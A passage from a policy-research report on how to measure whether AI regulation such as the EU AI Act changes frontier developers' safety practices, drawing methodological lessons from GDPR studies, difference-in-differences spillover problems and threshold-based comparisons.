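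The mix of companies changed too. OpenAI appears only in Zhu's earlier group, while Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only in the later one. Of the two developers in both groups, Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The coding is also uncertain, because AI models assisted with it and no second person coded the changes independently.

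Finally, outsiders mostly see what companies disclose, not what they do. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from its voluntary policy to its legal compliance framework without mentioning the move in its explanation of the new policy. Someone who read only the policy might conclude that Anthropic had given up the audits, and neither document can show whether any audit took place.

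Counting references to a law is no more reliable. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found that developers who share models and applications on Hugging Face rarely mention the AI Act explicitly, and that some who mention it claim it doesn't apply to their model. A company can also obey a law without naming it, so a missing reference proves little.

### When the comparison group changes too

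The most common way to estimate what developers would have done without a rule is difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in a group that the rule covers and subtract the change over the same period in a group it doesn't cover. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as better training methods. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, and if the rule had no effect on the comparison group.

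Frontier developers can easily break the second condition. Suppose testers send dangerous requests to one company's chatbot in Europe and America, before and after an EU rule takes effect. The figures here are invented. Better training methods alone would have raised the refusal rate from 80% to 85% in both places. The rule adds another 7 percentage points wherever the company applies it.

| Where the company applies the rule | Europe | America | Estimated effect | True effect |
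| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe only | 80% to 92% (+12) | 80% to 85% (+5) | 12 − 5 = 7 points | 7 points in Europe, none in America |
| Worldwide | 80% to 92% (+12) | 80% to 92% (+12) | 12 − 12 = 0 points | 7 points in both places |

In the second row, the rule has improved the product in both markets instead of one, but the estimate is zero because the method subtracts the effect in America from the effect in Europe. If the company passed on only 3 of the 7 points to Americans, the estimate would be 4.

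An estimate of zero can therefore mean either that the rule had no effect or that it had the same effect in both regions. A before-and-after comparison would show the 12-point rise in both regions, but it couldn't separate the 7 points that came from the rule from the 5 that came from better training. Comparing regions is least reliable for changes to the weights, which developers rarely vary by region, and more reliable for filters and settings.

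Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If the company moved safety staff from its American product to its European one, refusals in America might reach only 82%. The estimate would then be 10 points, although Europe had gained only 7.

### How economists studied the GDPR

Research on the GDPR shows similar problems, with many more companies to study. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. It counted the outside domains each site contacted when its page loaded, since these contacts can pass on a visitor's data. It then sorted the sites by the location of the owner and the audience, and estimated the immediate change when the GDPR took effect.

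| Website's owner | Audience | GDPR applies | Change in outside domains contacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% |

The last row may show a Brussels effect. If it does, using those sites as the comparison group would understate the effect on fully European sites by more than a quarter, putting it at about 5.4 points instead of 7.6. If something else had made websites everywhere cut their outside contacts that month, 5.4 would be the better estimate. Peukert and colleagues examined one such possibility, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, which broke ten weeks before the GDPR took effect. They found that contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal. They still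 avoid strong causal claims because they had no clear comparison group.

In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) used difference-in-differences to compare 294 websites, some aimed mainly at the EU and some not, over 32 months. The average number of trackers, pieces of software that can follow users across sites, rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on the EU sites and from 9.3 to 19.4 on the others. The estimated effect is the difference between these increases, about four fewer trackers per EU site, or 15% fewer than those sites would otherwise have had. A before-and-after comparison of the EU sites alone would have suggested that the GDPR increased tracking.

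The estimate depends heavily on how many trackers the EU sites would have added without the GDPR. Miller and colleagues assume that they would have added the same number as the other sites. If their tracker counts had instead grown by the same percentage, the EU sites would have ended with about 35 trackers each, and the reduction would be about 34%. In a much larger sample of 29,735 websites, the estimated effect shrank to about one tracker. Every check found a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

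Two other papers looked for spillover directly. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) proposes sorting websites outside the EU by their share of EU visitors, because a site with many Europeans has more reason to follow the GDPR for everyone. It found no worrying spillover in its comparison group. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that average weekly visits by people outside the EU fell from 3.16 million to 2.84 million on EU websites but rose on other websites. That pattern rules out complete spillover, but some of these people may have switched to other sites, which would make the GDPR's effect look larger than it was. Both tests concern visitors' behaviour, so they don't contradict the finding of Peukert and colleagues that site owners outside the EU changed their technology.

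The GDPR also affected firms' use of data beyond websites. Johnson's review cites a study by Demirer and colleagues, who looked at customers of Microsoft's cloud service. In the GDPR's second year, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing, relative to American firms.

Several lessons carry over to AI models:

- **Sort by exposure.** Researchers could compare developers by the share of their revenue that comes from the EU. If EU rules drive practice, developers with more to lose there should change more, even if each applies the changes worldwide.
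- **Keep measuring.** The websites' total contacts with outside domains soon returned to their earlier upward trend, although the reduction in contacts that set cookies lasted longer. A developer might also comply carefully for the first model report and less carefully for the fifth.
- **Check enforcement.** Johnson notes that regulators did not fine the website and advertising industry over its practices until the end of 2020, so studies of 2018 measured the response to a law that regulators barely enforced against it. Until August 2026 the AI Act's model rules were in a similar position.

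There are far fewer AI developers to compare than websites. Peukert and colleagues could count contacts automatically on more than 110,000 sites, whereas Zhu found only twelve developers with a public safety framework. Outsiders can also test models' refusals automatically, but they can't use a web crawler to count the employees who have access to a model's weights.

### Comparisons that the rules make possible

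Researchers could use the thresholds in the laws as one way to make up for the missing comparison. Two models just above and just below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations should be similar except for the extra duties, so a sharp difference in how their developers test them would suggest that the law had an effect. Researchers could make the same comparison around SB 53's revenue threshold. Studying a developer whose largest model falls between the EU's compute threshold and California's higher one would also help to separate the effects of the two laws.

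This design needs reliable figures for training compute and revenue, which many developers keep private. It also needs enough developers close to each threshold, and there may be none near the revenue one. Developers also choose how much compute to use. One that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the extra duties probably cares less about safety than one that goes over the threshold, and comparing them would exaggerate the law's effect. But a cluster of models just below the compute threshold would be evidence that the AI Act had changed how developers train.

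Companies have until August 2027 to bring their older models into compliance with the AI Act, so researchers could compare these models with newer ones from the same company. They would need to run the same tests on both at regular intervals and obtain a record of every safety update. The comparison could mislead because companies neglect ageing products whatever the law requires, and because better security for the new model may also protect the old one.

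What developers do shortly before the deadline may be better evidence of the law's effect. If a developer strengthens the safeguards on a three-year-old model in July 2027, when few customers still use it, the law is the most likely reason. If it withdraws the model instead, its remaining models will look safer on average even though none has improved.

xAI accepted only the Code's safety chapter. If signing matters, its safety practices should have moved closer to those of the full signatories after July 2025, while its copyright and documentation practices lagged behind. A researcher would need evidence from before and after that date for each area. Even a clear result would come from one company, which may have signed the chapter that required the least change. The AI Act also binds xAI in all three areas, so the comparison could measure only what the Code adds to the Act.

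The AI Office could create a better comparison itself. It doesn't have the staff to examine every provider closely at once, so it could choose at random which of several similar providers to question first. Any early difference between the providers questioned and those still waiting would then be due to the questions or to chance. This could work for training summaries, where dozens of providers have the same duty, but not for frontier developers, because there are too few of them. Providers still waiting might also hear about the questions and prepare, which would hide part of the effect.

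Interviews can reveal decisions that are not publicly documented. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of GDPR research, describes how Härting and colleagues interviewed 13 German data-protection experts and then tested the resulting hypotheses with 103 survey responses. At an AI developer, the most useful interviewees would be the people who schedule tests and approve releases. A researcher should ask them about one decision at a time, for example why a particular test took four weeks and who had asked for it to take two. Compliance staff may overstate the law's importance, while engineers may not know that a request came from the legal department. Confidentiality agreements could also keep the best-informed people from talking.

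The advantage of documents released in lawsuits is that they were written before anyone asked for an explanation. An email arguing for another week of tests "because of the AI Act" would be stronger evidence of the Act's influence than a press release. Researchers would need the whole discussion, including drafts and replies, because a single quotation may reflect a view the company rejected. Lawsuits also produce documents mainly about products that have harmed someone, and settlements can keep those documents secret.

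### Three explanations and their predictions

The evidence so far fits three accounts of how regulation relates to safety practice. The accounts overlap, but each implies a prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | If lawmakers repealed the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation drives practice | Developers with different strategies change the same practice around the same legal date, even when customers don't care about it | Most developers would cut back |
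| Regulation sets a floor under what leaders already do | The weakest developers improve while the leaders hardly change | The weakest would cut back first |
| Developers' own strategy drives both practice and rules | Practice follows new capabilities, scandals and rivals, including where no rule applies | Little would change |

The case for crediting regulation is strongest where companies gain nothing commercially from complying. The late rush of training summaries is one example, since no customer chooses a chatbot for its summary of training data. If regulation caused that rush, there should also be similar jumps in less visible work, such as incident reporting and protection against theft by insiders. Any evidence of those jumps would be in the confidential reports that the AI Office holds.

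On the second account, a law mainly prevents backsliding and raises standards at companies that do little. That fits Anthropic's statement that much of its compliance framework described what it had been doing for years. Leaders could still loosen their voluntary promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026, provided that they stayed above the legal minimum. Mistral is harder for this account to explain, because it signed the Code and still came last in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. But the Commission couldn't yet impose fines then, so the 2027 or 2028 ranking would be a fairer test.

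In the third account, the companies' plans partly shape the rule itself. Crum argues that AI companies cannot win the public's trust on their own and that regulation can give people a reason to trust their products. A developer who believes this might adopt outside testing to reassure customers and support a law requiring it for the same reason. The law and the practice would then appear together without one causing the other. OpenAI's apparently voluntary pause in September 2026 fits this account best.

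Relaxing a rule could help researchers tell the explanations apart better than adding another would. If the proposed GDPR change on AI training becomes law, they could check whether companies still replace real names and remove identifying details in their next training sets. If several developers quickly stopped, that would suggest they had been doing it because of the old rule. If they all continued, the reason could be their own strategy, customer pressure or the cost of dismantling a working system.
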